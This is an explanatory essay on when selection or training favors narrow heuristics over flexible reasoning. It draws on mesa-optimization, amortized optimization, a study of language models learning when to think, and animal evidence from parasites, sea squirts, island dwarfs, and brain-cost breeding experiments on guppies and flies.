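# When optimization pressure favors less general cognition over flexible reasoning

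## What would it mean for selection to favor less general cognition?

Optimization pressure is the tendency of a selection or training process to make better-scoring variants more common. Natural selection exerts it on animals, and training exerts it on the numbers inside a neural network. Sometimes the pressure produces flexible reasoners, such as humans. Often it produces something simpler, such as an animal that runs on fixed responses, or a network that does well in training with a narrow rule where a general procedure would also have worked. Both processes favor variants that score better, whether or not their cognition is general, and flexible thinking takes energy, tissue or time that a fixed response saves.

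*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the outer process that shapes a system the base optimizer. Natural selection and gradient descent are both examples. In natural selection, individuals in a population differ and pass some of their differences on. Those that leave more surviving offspring leave more copies of their genes, so the mix of genes shifts over generations. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, adjusts a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. At each step, the training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

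### Four things that pass for general cognition

"General cognition" may mean the amount of neural machinery, the ability to learn within a lifetime, search or planning at the moment of decision, or the breadth of tasks a system can handle. Outside humans, a system can have much of one and little of another. They are easy to treat as one thing because humans have a lot of all four.

The smallest known insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, compared with some 810,000 neurons in a worker honeybee. They still fly, mate and search for hosts, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. A large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's, but *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* describes mammals' behavioral repertoires as not much larger than those of insects. Brain size is a poor measure of behavioral breadth, although it does predict learning among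 bees.

Learning does not need much tissue either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?* (Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero, 2022) discusses an experiment in which these worms learned to solve a T-shaped maze after a single training trial with food. A person can also lose most of the ability to learn new facts and still reason well. The patient known as H.M. lost much of the hippocampal region of his brain to surgery in 1953 and afterwards could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. His IQ was still 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

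Planning can also survive in a small brain, at least for a narrow purpose. *Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, often by a roundabout route. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which the spider sat on top of a tower and could see two displays, one with lures made from prey and one with dead leaves, each reached by a separate walkway. Shallow water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus, so the only dry route to the prey began with climbing down the tower and walking away from the prey. Results from such experiments suggest that the spider chooses a detour before setting out. A classical chess engine also looks many moves ahead, but it has no neurons, plays only one game, and learns nothing from playing it.

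Anyone who claims that selection has favored less general cognition has to specify what shrank. A lineage can lose neurons and keep every behavior it still uses, and a neural network can get better at its training task while still handling only a narrow range of situations.

### Rules, stored answers and search

Tic-tac-toe requires no reasoning at run time, when a system has to act. A player can avoid ever losing by following about eight rules in order: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise set up a double threat or prevent one, otherwise take the center, and so on. Each rule is a heuristic, which maps situations directly to responses and works only in the range of cases that shaped it. The same rules would be much less useful on a four-by-four board. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as an example of a task for which a base optimizer doesn't need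 to produce anything more elaborate than such heuristics.

A system can't prepare for unfamiliar mazes by memorizing turns, because a ten-by-ten grid alone allows more than 10^40 different mazes with a single route between any two cells. But a short procedure can solve any of them. It marks the entrance 0, every open cell next to it 1, every unmarked open cell next to those 2, and so on until the numbers reach the exit. Following the decreasing numbers back from the exit then traces a shortest path in reverse. The procedure needs no knowledge of any particular maze, but because it works out each route from scratch, it may have to visit nearly every cell. A memorized route takes only one lookup per turn, so memory is better for a creature that lives its whole life in one maze.

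Storing the results of earlier optimization is a general technique, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets it out formally. Take a family of problems in which a context *x* (a robot's current position, say) determines an objective *f*(*y*; *x*), and the task is to find the answer *y* that makes *f* as small as possible:

*y*\*(*x*) = arg min over *y* of *f*(*y*; *x*)

A conventional solver searches for *y*\*(*x*) from scratch for each *x*. Amortized optimization instead trains a model on many contexts until it maps *x* straight to a good *y*. The term "amortized" refers to spreading out the computation that optimizing requires. In one example from Amos, a trained model produced solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took about eight seconds. A "fully amortized" model does not use *f* after training,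 so it cannot check its answer in an unfamiliar case. Such models tend to work best when the solutions are predictable and the range of contexts is not too large. "Semi-amortized" models continue to use *f* to improve the answer, usually over several steps.

An amortized policy is a way of acting that was optimized beforehand, in training or evolution, and that the system only looks up or applies at run time. It may consist of one heuristic or millions. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls the alternative direct optimization, in which the system computes a response to the situation it faces. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized one has to be trained on millions of games. Many systems do some of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned networks to pick out promising moves and a tree search to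 look ahead from them. Millidge notes that people also mix the two, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the internal process, not the result. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very effectively, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term, make the same distinction in biology, where plants carry out responses that evolution selected, while humans also plan toward goals of their own. They argue that sufficiently varied training will tend to produce mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer need not be general. A network that had learned to search through chess moves for a checkmate would qualify and might be useless at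 anything else. General-purpose search also requires a procedure that takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and finds a solution at run time.

### The dispute over "search"

Researchers disagree about whether networks learn to search partly because they define "search" differently.

In the narrow sense, a system searches when it generates candidate answers, scores them and keeps the best. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls this selection and contrasts it with control, where a system gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes, as a thermostat or heat-seeking missile does. Demski notes that the definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection. It therefore excludes plants, which reach complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no apparent goal represented inside them. Selection can also be part of control, as when a chess engine selects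 among moves to control a game.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) observes that people rarely solve problems by search in the narrow sense. They shrink the problem first. Chess masters remember positions by grouping pieces into familiar patterns, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Someone planning a long journey starts from the fact that it will take a flight, which rules out most plans without listing them. A broader definition therefore counts as search any procedure that can solve problems from a wide class, whatever its method. Critics object that this includes too much. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, computes the answer without ever considering a wrong one, so calling it search seems strange. Defenders reply that the class of problems must be broad, which excludes methods tied to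 one kind of problem, though nobody has said exactly how broad.

The narrow sense is useful for thinking about how much computation a search takes, since each candidate has to be generated and scored. The broad sense is better for thinking about generality, because a planner that works through constraints is no less flexible if it never lists options. An experimenter who looks for lists of candidates inside a network and finds none has therefore ruled out only one way of searching.

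### A break-even rule

Suppose a fixed rule gives the right response most of the time and fails in a fraction *q* of cases. Flexible cognition gains *b* in each case where the rule fails, and it costs *c* at every decision. Over many decisions the average gain is *q* times *b*, so selection favors flexible cognition only when

*q* × *b* > *c*

Suppose a foraging animal spends 2 calories thinking through each decision, and doing so gains it 50 calories whenever habit would have failed. If habit fails once in a hundred decisions, thinking gains an average of half a calorie per decision but uses two. An animal that never thinks therefore does better, even though it makes more mistakes. The break-even failure rate is *c*/*b*, here 2/50, or 4 percent. If habit fails one time in ten, thinking gains an average of five calories per decision, well above the two it uses. Higher stakes can also favor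 thinking. With a failure rate of 1 percent, thinking is worthwhile if it gains the animal more than 200 calories each time habit would have failed.

That version assumes the animal spends the full energy of thinking on every decision. An animal that could tell when its habits were about to fail would think only then. If detecting this takes *d* calories per decision, the condition becomes *q* × (*b* − *c*) > *d*. With failures at 1 percent and the other figures as before, the left side is 0.48 calories, so occasional thinking can be worthwhile where constant thinking is not, provided detection uses less than that per decision. Detection doesn't reduce upkeep, however, because brain tissue uses energy whether or not the animal is thinking.

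Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose a rule of this kind for animal decisions. In their model, an animal plans about an action only when the expected value of knowing the action's true worth exceeds the reward it could have collected in the meantime. The value of knowing takes the place of *q* × *b*, and it is high when the habitual estimates for two actions are close and uncertain, so that better information might change the choice. The forgone reward is the average reward per second multiplied by the seconds that planning takes, so it is largest when rewards are coming in fast. For simplicity, the model assumes that planning yields perfect information. It still fits an old observation that rats in T-mazes at first pause at the junction and look from side to side, but do so much less after long practice.

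The gain *b* can be close to zero even in a task that seems to call for planning. Psychologists often use the "two-step task" to tell planning from habit in people. A player's first choice leads to one of two further choices, with a 70 percent chance of the expected one. The second choice may pay money, at odds that drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning, over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. The planners earned no more than the others. When Kool and colleagues redesigned the task so that planning earned more reward, human participants planned more.

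Language models that write out their reasoning before answering face a similar choice. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing little, brief or long reasoning. In the two quicker modes, a correct answer earned less reward the longer it was. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average response fell from 4,796 tokens (word fragments) to 2,811, while accuracy fell only from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. The model used long reasoning mostly for the hard problems.

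An earlier version with two modes, short and long, failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions were short, and extra tokens did not help solve the remaining puzzles, so *q* was close to zero. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was choosing one mode for everything. It chose long when brevity earned no bonus and short when the bonus was too large. Even then, the "short" responses ran to about 1,000 tokens, the same as the "long" ones, so the model had changed only the label. In the later, successful version, Kassenaar and colleagues had to supplement the incentive to use fewer tokens with a cap on the length of the quicker modes and a correction that kept any one mode from crowding out the rest. Training can therefore struggle to find a mixture of habit and thought even when that mixture would score best.

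Whether selection favors flexible cognition in a given animal or network therefore depends on what determines *q*, *b* and *c*, and on whether *c* affects selection at all. An animal needs food to fuel its brain. A network that performs the same amount of computation on every input needs no extra resources to use all of it, but any computation it uses for search is unavailable for anything else. If the trainers add a penalty on running time, Hubinger and colleagues expect the base optimizer to work out heuristics in advance and leave less search to the model.

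## What happened to the nervous systems of parasites, sessile animals and island dwarfs?

If neural tissue persists only where it is worth maintaining, some lineages should have lost it when their way of life changed. Several have, and parasites have lost the most.

### Parasites

Myxozoans are microscopic parasites that alternate between worms and vertebrates, often fish. They consist of so few cells that zoologists originally classified them as protists, alongside amoebas. Their genes place them among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals. *Genomic insights into the evolutionary origin of Myxozoa within Cnidaria* (Chang, Neuhof and colleagues, 2015) notes that they still have capsules resembling a jellyfish's stinging structures. Free-living cnidarians have a simple net of nerves, but according to *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*, myxozoans have lost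 their nerve cells, sensory cells and gut.

In *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of the lost nerves in the genome of *Myxobolus honghuensis*, a parasite of carp. They found 5 of 11 genes associated with the receiving side of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) and 1 of 8 associated with making neurotransmitters. Three of the five myxozoan species they compared had none of these genes. They suggest that the surviving genes could belong to a miniature nervous system that nobody has yet seen. The genes are weak evidence for one, since sponges also have many synapse genes but no neurons.

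Elsewhere in the genome, the gene families that expanded contain 2,068 genes, while those that contracted contain only 90. Many of the expanded families help the parasite invade tissue or process energy, so the lineage lost its nerves while gaining genes it uses inside a fish.

One explanation for the loss of nerves is that parasites had little use for them once a host supplied their food, so those without nerves did better. Another is that selection stopped preserving the nerves, and harmful mutations built up by chance. *Myxozoan parasite genomes assembled from contaminated host data* warns against ruling out chance as a cause of the changes in myxozoan genomes. Selection favored less neural machinery only under the first explanation.

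Orthonectids, which live in various marine invertebrates, still have neurons, but very few. The feeding stage is a mass of tissue inside the host. It produces tiny males and females that leave the host, mate and never eat. Zoologists once took orthonectids for primitive animals, halfway between single cells and true animals. Nikolaeva, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida*, instead place them among the annelids, the segmented worms. Part of their evidence is a pair of neighboring genes that orthonectids share with most annelids and with only six other species in a database of nearly 16,000 animals. Some analyses put orthonectids on a nearby branch, but that placement also implies that they descend from more complex animals.

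*The structure of the muscular and nervous systems* (2016) reports that a female *Intoshia linei* has about 369 cells, based on staining the nucleus of each one. Skin, eggs and the genital pore account for 324 and muscle for another 35, which leaves about 10 nerve cells, or 12 at most. *Extreme Genome and Nervous System Streamlining in the Invertebrate Parasite Intoshia variabili* (Slyusarev, Starunov and colleagues, 2020) reports that this smaller relative has only about two nerve cells in the male and four in the female, and has lost half of the known genes for developing and connecting neurons.

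Parasitism alone can't explain numbers this low, because another orthonectid, *Rhopalura ophiocomae*, has 200 neurons in its ganglion, or nerve cluster (Slyusarev, Skalon and Starunov, 2024, *Evolution of Orthonectida body plan*). Body size probably matters too. A male *I. variabili* is about 35 micrometers long, less than the width of many human hairs, so it has little room for cells of any kind. It swims mainly by beating the tiny hairs on its skin, and uses its muscles to inject sperm.

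Other parasites keep a brain only while they use it. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) describes *Sacculina*, a barnacle whose larva develops a small brain, finds a suitable crab and explores its body for a place to attach. The larva then injects a mass of cells into the crab and leaves its brain behind. *Sacculina*'s ancestors were free-living barnacles that kept their brains into adulthood.

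### The sea squirt's second brain

A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a place to settle, then breaks down much of its nervous system and develops an adult one, including a new brain. The popular story that the animal eats its own brain because it will never move again leaves out this regrowth.

The larva of *Ciona*, a widely studied sea squirt, is about a millimeter long and looks like a tadpole. In *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis*, Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen (2016) used electron microscope images of thin slices to map the connections in its central nervous system, and found 177 neurons and 6,618 synapses. *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate* reports that these neurons, along with some sensory neurons elsewhere in the body, let the larva orient itself by gravity and light and react to dimming or touch.

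After a few days, the larva attaches itself to a surface and turns into a filter feeder. Its tail shrinks away, and it loses its nerve cord and most of its neurons. An earlier count, described in *Women in tunicate research*, found that about 68 percent of the roughly 335 cells in the larval nervous system were not neurons. *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* reports that some of the non-neuronal supporting cells act as stem cells during metamorphosis and produce most of the adult's neurons.

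The adult brain consists mainly of a ganglion and a neighboring gland. It probably integrates information and regulates hormones, according to *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*. Although the adult has lost the larva's photoreceptors, changes in light can still make it release eggs and sperm or contract the siphons through which it pumps water. According to Nautilus, the adult's brain is larger than the larva's. *Ciona* therefore loses the circuits for swimming and choosing where to settle, but keeps a brain. Clams and oysters are better examples of the effects of a settled life, because they descend from snail-like animals that grazed on the seabed and have lost the entire head.

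### Estimating relative brain size

Researchers can't count an extinct mammal's neurons, but they can get a good estimate of its brain volume from its skull, because the brain nearly filled the braincase. For *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025) measured 287 museum fox skulls. They sealed the smaller openings with putty, filled each braincase with glass beads about a millimeter wide and poured the beads into a measuring cylinder. They counted each cubic centimeter as one gram of brain and estimated body mass from the width of the two knobs where the skull meets the spine.

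Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists usually work with relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. Schoenberger and colleagues used a common measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ). With both masses in grams,

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An EQ of 1 means the brain is as large as expected for a mammal of that weight. The formula predicts a 35-gram brain for a 5-kilogram mammal and a 19-gram brain for a 2-kilogram one. The smaller animal's brain is a larger share of its body even though both have an EQ of 1.

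An alternative is to fit a line to the animals under study and measure how far each species falls above or below it. Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, did this for 60 living and extinct primates. With brain mass in milligrams and body mass in grams, their line is

log₁₀(brain mass) = 2.18 + 0.684 × log₁₀(body mass)

It predicts a brain of about 300 grams for a 65-kilogram primate. Human brains average about 1,330 grams.

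To find out whether a lineage's brain has shrunk, researchers also need the size of its ancestors' brains, which they estimate from a dated family tree. The simplest method assumes that brain size changes at random and tends to change more over longer periods. The best estimate for an ancestor is then a weighted average of its descendants, with the closest ones counting most. This estimate is biased when a trait has a trend. If brains have been growing in every lineage, all the living descendants have larger brains than the ancestor did, so the average is too high.

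Montgomery and colleagues therefore added fossils and tested for trends. A model with an upward trend fit both absolute and relative brain size better than one without, while body mass showed no trend. Their estimate of brain mass in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees fell from 569 grams without fossils to 426 grams with them, and to 339 grams once the model also included the trend.

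Despite this upward trend, brains shrank on 10 of the 70 branches of the primate tree, and bodies shrank on all 10. Relative brain size fell on only three branches, mostly because the body grew faster than the brain, as may have happened in gorillas. The method compares only the two ends of each branch, so it would miss a brain that shrank and then grew back.

### Island dwarfs

Large mammals often evolve smaller bodies on islands, where food is limited and predators are few. Biologists long thought these mammals' brains shrank even more than their bodies. A leading example was *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats from the Balearic Islands, whose brain was about half the size of those of similar-sized bovids (the family that includes cattle, sheep and goats). Food scarcity is the usual explanation.

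Schoenberger and colleagues compared their foxes with island mammals from earlier studies, and found more increases in EQ than decreases:

| Island species | Mainland relative | Change in EQ | Change in body mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf elephant (*Palaeoloxodon falconeri*) | *P. antiquus* | +2.6 | −7,787 |
| Sardinian canid (*Cynotherium*) | *Xenocyon* | +0.30 | −18 |
| Dwarf deer (*Candiacervus*) | Fallow deer | +0.11 | −13.7 |
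| Channel Island fox | Gray fox | +0.09 | −1.65 |
| Malagasy hippo (*Hippopotamus lemerlei*) | Common hippo | +0.07 | −1,120 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Early *Homo erectus* | −0.47 | −23 |
| *Myotragus* | *Gallogoral* | −0.53 | −91 |
| *Litovoi*, a mammal from the age of dinosaurs | *Ptilodus* | −0.57 | +0.1 |

*Litovoi* was no smaller than its mainland relative, so only two of the dwarfs show a decrease. The figure for *Myotragus* may be too large, because no brain measurements exist for its closest relatives and it was compared with a later animal instead.

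The table shows a slight increase for the hippo, but Weston and Lister (2009) found in *Insular dwarfism in hippos and a model for brain size reduction in Homo floresiensis* that the brains of extinct Malagasy hippos were up to 30 percent smaller than that of a mainland hippo scaled down to the same body mass.

Both results can be right because they depend on how much the brain is expected to shrink with the body. The EQ formula's exponent of two-thirds describes differences between mammal species. Within a single species, large and small adults differ much less in brain size, and Weston and Lister considered an exponent of 0.35. Suppose an island hippo has a quarter of its ancestor's body mass and a brain 43 percent as large. With an exponent of two-thirds, the expected brain size is 40 percent of the ancestor's, so the island hippo's EQ is slightly higher. With an exponent of 0.35, the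 expected size is 62 percent, so the brain is about 30 percent smaller than expected. The choice of baseline may also explain why Montgomery and colleagues list elephants among the animals whose relative brain size appears to have fallen, while a dwarf elephant shows the largest increase in the table.

The Channel Island fox lives on six islands off California and is about two-thirds the size of the mainland gray fox. Schoenberger and colleagues found that its EQ was higher than the gray fox's on five of the islands, with the largest increase, 0.22, on Santa Cruz. It was lower, by 0.09, only on San Nicolas, the most isolated island and the poorest in resources. The researchers suggest that foxes need larger brains to climb trees for food and, on two islands, to compete with skunks. These explanations don't fit every island. San Miguel has no trees, but the increase there was as large as on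 wooded Santa Catalina. Santa Rosa has both trees and skunks, but the increase there was only 0.08.

Domestication tends to reduce relative brain size, perhaps because people provide food and shelter. People probably carried foxes to the three southern islands, but two of those populations have a higher EQ than the gray fox, so Schoenberger and colleagues doubt that anyone truly domesticated them.

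As with the hippos, the result for the foxes depends on the baseline. The line that Schoenberger and colleagues fitted to gray foxes predicts a brain of about 34 cubic centimeters for a 2.2-kilogram animal, while their line for island foxes predicts about 29. The island fox therefore has a large brain for a mammal of its size, but possibly a small one for a gray fox scaled down to that size. This comparison is rough because the two lines do not differ significantly, and errors in estimating body mass from skulls would make both look flatter than they are.

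*Homo floresiensis* was a human relative about a meter tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, with a brain of about 380 grams. Some researchers argued that the first skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder. This argument became much harder to defend in 2016, when van den Bergh and colleagues described similarly small fossils, about 700,000 years old, from another site on the island.

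How unusual the brain of *Homo floresiensis* was depends on the species' weight and ancestry, both of which are uncertain. Montgomery and colleagues calculated the change in its relative brain size for body masses from 16 to 32 kilograms and for several possible ancestors. If it weighed 32 kilograms and descended from a typical *Homo erectus*, its relative brain size fell by about 40 percent, more than on any other primate branch they studied. If it weighed 16 kilograms and descended from the smaller-brained people who lived at Dmanisi, in Georgia, its relative brain size rose by about 30 percent. They concluded that at the lower body masses, its small brain was consistent with brain evolution in other primates.

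Island life seems to favor larger brains in birds. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol et al., 2018) analyzed more than 1,900 species and found that island birds have larger brains for their size than their mainland relatives. Most of the difference evolved after the birds arrived, so it can't be fully explained by larger-brained birds being better at colonizing islands. One possible reason is that birds on a remote island can't easily leave when food runs short, so they have to find something else to eat.

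Relative brain size can fall on the mainland too. Koalas have smaller, smoother brains than kangaroos and wallabies, and Nautilus links this to the koala's diet of eucalyptus leaves, which are toxic and low in nutrients. *Bigger is not always better* (Safi, Seid and Dechmann, 2005) found that relative brain size had fallen in fast-flying bats and risen in bat species that maneuver through complex habitats.

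### Brain size as evidence about cognition

Many of these animals stopped doing something that their ancestors' nervous systems controlled. Adult sea squirts don't steer, and adult orthonectids don't look for food. Scarce food is a proposed cause of brain reduction in *Myotragus*, the San Nicolas fox and the koala. Under the break-even rule, a simpler life reduces the benefit of flexible cognition, while scarce food makes its energy use harder to sustain. The two often occur together, and researchers can't tell from a skull which mattered more.

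A skull also can't show which abilities an animal lost, because brain volume includes the tissue that handles smell, sight and movement. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, has one of the largest increases in relative brain size in Montgomery and colleagues' primate tree, and part of its brain serves its sense of smell. In *Myotragus*, some sense organs shrank along with the brain, so its smaller brain may partly reflect poorer senses.

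Relative brain size can also rise while the number of neurons falls. Among primates, the number of neurons follows absolute brain size. If the same holds for foxes, an island fox with a higher encephalization quotient (EQ) than a gray fox probably has fewer neurons, because its brain is smaller. Researchers disagree about whether relative brain size or the number of neurons better predicts flexible behavior.

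Brain size is some indication of cognitive ability, and not only in bees. Schoenberger and colleagues cite evidence that carnivores with larger brains relative to their body size are better at solving problems. But *Homo floresiensis* probably made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Koalas, unlike the fossil species, can still be tested directly, but the neuroscientist Ken Ashwell told Nautilus that nobody has formally tested their cognition.

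## What does neural tissue cost, and what does losing it gain?

Researchers can measure how much energy neural tissue uses in living animals. They can also breed animals for larger brains or better learning and see what else changes.

### Why an idle neuron uses energy

A neuron keeps sodium ions mostly outside its membrane and potassium ions mostly inside, and it signals by letting some of them flow across. Ions also leak across when the cell is silent. Molecular pumps push them back using ATP, which cells use as fuel. Without the pumps, a neuron would soon be unable to signal, so it uses energy even when it isn't signaling.

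Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured this energy use in the light-sensing cells of four fly species. They placed an electrode in each cell, shone a flickering light on it and calculated from its voltage how much information it transmitted, in bits per second. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.) They also used the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to estimate how much ATP its pumps used. For a blowfly's cell in bright light, they estimated 7 billion molecules per second, close to the 6.5 billion that other researchers had calculated from the retina's oxygen consumption.

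A blowfly's photoreceptors used about 20 percent as much energy in complete darkness as in full daylight. Keeping them ready in the dark takes about 2 percent of the fly's resting metabolism. The running cost of a cognitive process includes this upkeep, because it covers what the process consumes when an animal keeps it as well as when the animal uses it.

Spare capacity also uses energy. A fruit fly's photoreceptor transmits at most about 200 bits per second, and a flesh fly's about 1,000. At those rates, the flesh fly's cell uses about 25 times as much energy. Even when both transmit at the same rate, it uses about ten times as much. Across the four species studied, doubling a cell's maximum rate slightly more than tripled its energy use, although four species are too few to fix the figure precisely. Niven and colleagues argue that this creates selective pressure to reduce a photoreceptor's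 capacity to the minimum that the fly's behavior requires.

### What a larger brain competes with

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Yet a resting human uses about as much energy as other mammals of the same size. The gut also uses a lot of energy, but the human gut is small for a primate of human size. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain this pattern, suggesting that richer food let human ancestors manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain.

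If that trade-off is general, species with large brains should have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested this in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011), using organs from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They compared each organ's weight with fat-free body weight, because fat adds weight but uses little energy. Neither the gut nor any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller in species with larger brains, but those species did tend to have less fat. Navarrete and colleagues suggested that fat and large brains are alternative ways to avoid starvation, since fat stores energy and a large brain helps an animal find food.

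Studies of fish and frogs have given the original hypothesis more support. *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication* (Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika in which species with larger brains had smaller guts. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) cites the same pattern among individual wood frogs. Its own study of 60 pipefish found no relationship between brain and gut size. Females with larger brains had less fat around their organs, but males with larger brains did not. Female pipefish produce eggs continuously, so the trade-off may appear only in animals with little energy to spare. The study compared several organs in 20 females, so the result could also be a coincidence.

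Correlations can easily miss this kind of trade-off. A well-fed animal can maintain both a larger brain and a larger gut, just as people with larger houses often have more expensive cars, even though they can't spend the same money on both.

Under the broader expensive-brain hypothesis, a lineage can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, by avoiding periods of scarcity, or by using less energy for something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023, *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*). An animal short of food can't save energy by reducing its brain's consumption, and an interrupted energy supply often does lasting damage. The worst season may therefore limit brain size more than the average season does.

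The problem is most severe for young animals. A young mammal's brain is large for its body and takes a lot of energy to develop, but the animal hasn't yet learned the skills that would help it find food. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that large brains evolved where parents could provide the food their young couldn't get themselves. Among birds, species that feed helpless chicks have larger adult brains for their size than species whose chicks find their own food.

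The expensive-brain hypothesis allows many ways to meet a brain's energy needs, so the lack of a correlation between brain size and the size of any one organ is only weak evidence against it. Breeding experiments are a stronger test because the experimenter changes the brain and can then see what else changes.

### Guppies with larger and smaller brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues ran such an experiment on guppies and published the first results in *Current Biology* in 2013. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* describes the procedure. The researchers began with three populations of 75 pairs. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they waited until each pair had produced at least two clutches. They then compared the parents' brain weights with those expected for fish of that length. From each population, they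 bred one line from the offspring of the largest-brained pairs and another from the offspring of the smallest-brained pairs, making six lines in all.

After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. The guts of the large-brained fish were about 20 percent smaller in males and 8 percent smaller in females, and their first clutches contained about 19 percent fewer young. By the fifth generation, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons.

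Later work on the same lines found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The large-brained fish did not feed more eagerly or digest food more efficiently, so nothing seems to have made up for their smaller gut. But *The quick are the dead* reports that they survived better when housed with predators. A smaller brain therefore brought more offspring and faster growth, but it would be better overall only in safe surroundings.

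The effect of the larger brains on cognition is less certain. In the first study, large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the conclusion that larger brains had made the fish better learners, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. A later experiment tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size did not predict which learning strategy a fish used.

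Aiello welcomed the guppy experiment but was wary of applying its results to other animals. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes her asking for similar work on mammals such as mice, which might compensate for larger brains in some other way.

### The price of learning

Researchers can test the drawbacks of better learning by breeding animals for it, whether or not brain size changes. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave fruit flies two fruit-flavored jellies, one containing bitter quinine. Later they offered both flavors without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavor that had not been bitter. Within about 15 generations, the flies learned much better.

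Mery and Kawecki reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) that larvae from lines selected for learning ability competed less well for scarce food than larvae from unselected lines, even though the competition did not require learning. Adults from fast-learning lines had lifespans about 15 percent shorter, according to The New York Times (2008).

The trade-off also works in the other direction. In two experiments, flies became worse at learning even though no one had selected against it. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from lines selected for long life learned almost 40 percent less well than ordinary flies when young, though not when old. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies whose ancestors had adapted to poor food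 were also worse at learning.

Using the ability can itself reduce survival. Flies form long-term memories, which require new proteins, when they rest between training sessions. Without rests, they form a less stable kind of memory that doesn't require new proteins. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies in both ways and then deprived them of food and water. Those that had formed long-term memories died about four hours (19 percent) earlier than untrained flies, according to Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research. The less stable kind of memory had no such effect.

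Flies appear to spend less energy on memory when they are starving. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* describes experiments by Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat in which starving flies stopped forming long-term memories of electric shocks. When the researchers forced them to form these memories, the flies died sooner.

The cost is harder to find in other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps from fast-learning lines with ordinary wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat, body size or number of eggs. But when the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, the ability gradually fell back to its original level, which suggests it had some small disadvantage. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, where using somewhat more energy might do little harm.

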